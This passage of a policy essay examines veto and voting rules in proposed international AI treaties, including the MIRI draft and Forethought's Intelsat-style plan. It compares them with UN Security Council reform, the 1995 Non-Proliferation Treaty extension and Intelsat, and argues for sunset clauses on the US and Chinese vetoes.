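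China says reform should first correct the injustice to Africa and has shown interest in rotating regional seats. But it opposes deadlines and does not want governments to start negotiating a text before they broadly agree, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). Russia would add African and Asian countries but no Western ones, which would exclude Germany. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in September that further meetings were due in December. In 2024 the Biden administration backed two permanent African seats without a veto.

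The Kuwaiti and Dutch chairs of the talks have suggested a compromise of six or seven "fixed regional seats". The General Assembly would elect countries to fill them for longer, renewable terms, apparently with the privileges of permanent members. Governments would periodically review the arrangement. This would let membership follow changes in power within each region, but the five current permanent members would keep their seats and vetoes.

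The Assembly's 2008 decision asked for a solution with the "widest possible political acceptance", but the thirteen members of Uniting for Consensus insist on consensus before negotiators adopt a text. India's ambassador called this a "disguised, de facto veto" on the talks themselves, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). He also insisted that every permanent member should hold a veto for as long as any does. That is harder to reconcile with the Group of Four's offer, which India itself presented in May, although a state could hold a veto it had promised not to use.

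### Who an AI treaty signed now would freeze in

The MIRI draft would give the United States and China vetoes because they currently lead in AI. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with great power or special leverage over AI might join the Executive Council, and leave the choice of states to negotiation. But after the treaty took effect, the United States and China would both have to agree to any new Council member. Each would have reason to refuse, because the new member would also get a veto and might side with the other.

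India would find it harder to rise under the MIRI draft treaty than it has under the UN Charter. The Charter did not stop India's economy from overtaking Britain's, but the draft would ban the large training runs and much of the research by which a country could catch up in AI. India could still gain leverage from its market or its electricity supply. It could also threaten to leave, but the exit terms would weaken that threat, because a departing state must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The same terms would apply to the United States and China, but other members would struggle to enforce them against either.

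Even with a seat on the Council, India would need an amendment to share the first two members' rights to approve medium-sized training runs and to receive all of the technical body's information, because the draft gives these rights to those two countries by name.

Europe has more to bargain with, because the coalition would need Dutch cooperation to control the machines that print advanced chips. Europe would do best to demand a seat before signing, since the treaty would oblige it to cooperate afterwards. In MacAskill's plan, Germany and the Netherlands are founders, but the European Union and India are not. Even if India bought all 23% of the shares on offer to outsiders, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States and no say in the founders' separate vote.

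Suppose that by 2040 India had a tenth of the world's AI compute, roughly China's share today, and China had 3%. Under the MIRI draft, China could still veto any decision and India could not. To avoid this, drafters could, for example, give a veto to any state with at least 10% of declared compute, recounted every five years. Governments would then have a reason to declare their chips, but also to build data centres they did not need. China is so close to 10% today that it would probably insist on a lower threshold.

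### Promises to reopen the terms

At San Francisco the great powers kept their voting rule but offered smaller states a later chance to reopen it. If no conference had reviewed the Charter by the Assembly's tenth annual session, Article 109 put a proposal to hold one on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then approve it. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed the next month. In the Council, the Soviet Union voted against the decision and France abstained, but the veto did not apply.

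The appropriate time never came. The Assembly asked a committee of all the members to propose a date, and renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965. In 1967 it kept the committee but stopped asking it to report by a set date. Sharei thinks governments should revive the idea, and Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, wants diplomats to start preparing. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members could still call a conference, even if the permanent five objected. The conference might put pressure on the five, but each of them would still have to ratify the outcome.

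Democracy Without Borders' *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter* proposes that willing states get around ratification by founding a new organisation, also called the United Nations, and transferring the old one's assets and duties to it. The article cites the American constitution of 1787, which needed nine states rather than the unanimity required by the earlier rules, and the replacement of the League by the UN and of GATT by the WTO. But great powers led both of those international changes. A new AI agency founded without the United States and China would be free of their vetoes, but it would also lack the two members it most needed.

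The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a firmer date. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a bomb before 1967, which are the same five that hold the veto. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and other countries did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever. The final text required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970, where a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

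In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews and a list of aims that included a test ban by 1996, and backed a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The other members gave up the chance to make renewal conditional on disarmament every few years. Their position had been weak because the renewal clause covered the whole treaty. Letting the treaty lapse would have ended the nuclear powers' special status in law, but it would also have released the other members' own neighbours and rivals from their promises not to build bombs.

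Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, is the most encouraging precedent. Its interim terms of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%, however many countries joined. The most important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States accepted a duty to renegotiate in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms. The United States convened the talks in 1969. The definitive terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and removed an American company as manager of the system.

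The United States could have stalled, because the interim terms remained in force until others replaced them. It probably gave way because it wanted a worldwide system that would win friends in the Cold War, and such a system required other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Intelsat shows that a dominant state will sometimes keep a promise to share power if it still needs its partners. But Intelsat's satellites carried mainly commercial traffic, and the armed forces had separate systems, so the United States risked less than it would by giving up control over AI.

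### What must lapse

A sunset clause is a treaty provision that ends a right or arrangement on a set date unless the members renew it. Neither of the two main AI drafts contains one for voting rights.

The treaty in the MIRI draft would last indefinitely. All its members would meet every three years to review it, but only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block an amendment that removed its own veto. Scher and colleagues want the consensus rule to protect the training limits, but a treaty can make the limits hard to relax without making two countries' privileges equally hard to remove.

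The draft treaty in Forethought's plan is explicitly interim. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The text does not provide for a missed deadline, so the interim terms would presumably continue, and the United States could use its 52% to block any replacement it disliked. The deadline is also badly timed, because by then the United States might have had AGI for five years and need its partners much less than it needed them for satellites.

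| Arrangement | What the members must agree on | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Ending or narrowing the vetoes | The vetoes continue |
| Charter review of 1955 | A date for the conference | No conference meets and the vetoes continue |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | How long to extend the treaty | The whole treaty is in doubt |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Definitive terms | The American majority continues |
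| Scher and colleagues | Amending the treaty | The vetoes continue |
| Forethought | Definitive arrangements | Not specified |
| A sunset clause for vetoes | Renewing the vetoes | The vetoes end |

Only the last rule requires a country to seek others' agreement to keep its privilege. Even with frequent reviews, the country could refuse every change. The renewal vote must be free of vetoes and include other members. If the United States and China decided alone, they could renew each other's vetoes for as long as it suited both.

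An AI treaty could end both vetoes after fifteen years unless two-thirds of all members vote to extend them for another five. It would also have to specify the voting rule that replaces them. Majority rule would require a larger council than the one in the MIRI draft.

The agency itself should have no end date. Otherwise the United States or China could close it by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did to the UN investigations into Syria and North Korea. The training limits and inspections should continue whatever happens to the vetoes, so that other members can challenge the vetoes without endangering the agency. States without nuclear weapons could not do this in 1995, because threatening the nuclear powers' privilege would have endangered the whole Non-Proliferation Treaty.

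### Whether a temporary veto would be enough

A government that would join because it has a veto may refuse to join if that veto will expire. In the earlier example of ten decisions, membership was worth +8 to a state when it and its rival could both veto anything, and −14 under majority rule. Suppose the agency makes ten such decisions every year and members cannot leave. A government that values each year's results 10% less than the previous year's would join if the vetoes lasted at least ten years before majority rule began. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year would need them to last about twenty. If the state could leave freely, even a short veto would persuade it to join, but it would leave as soon as the others could outvote it.

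France began boycotting the European Economic Community's Council six months before wider majority voting was due to start. But when the European Union adopted a new voting formula in 2014, it let any member request the old one until 31 March 2017, and that right expired on schedule without a crisis. Much less was at stake, because the change adjusted voting weights and removed no country's veto. The United States and China would have at least as much reason to resist as France did, so a treaty that ended all their vetoes on one day might lose one or both countries.

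A partial expiry would be easier to accept. Each country could begin with a veto over every decision and, after fifteen years, keep it only for the decisions it feared most, such as inspections of its own military sites. In the same example, narrow vetoes were worth twice as much to each state as full ones, so both would gain when the wider vetoes ended, provided the remaining ones covered every decision that could seriously harm them. The treaty would have to define those decisions at the start, because neither government would sign if the other members could define them later.
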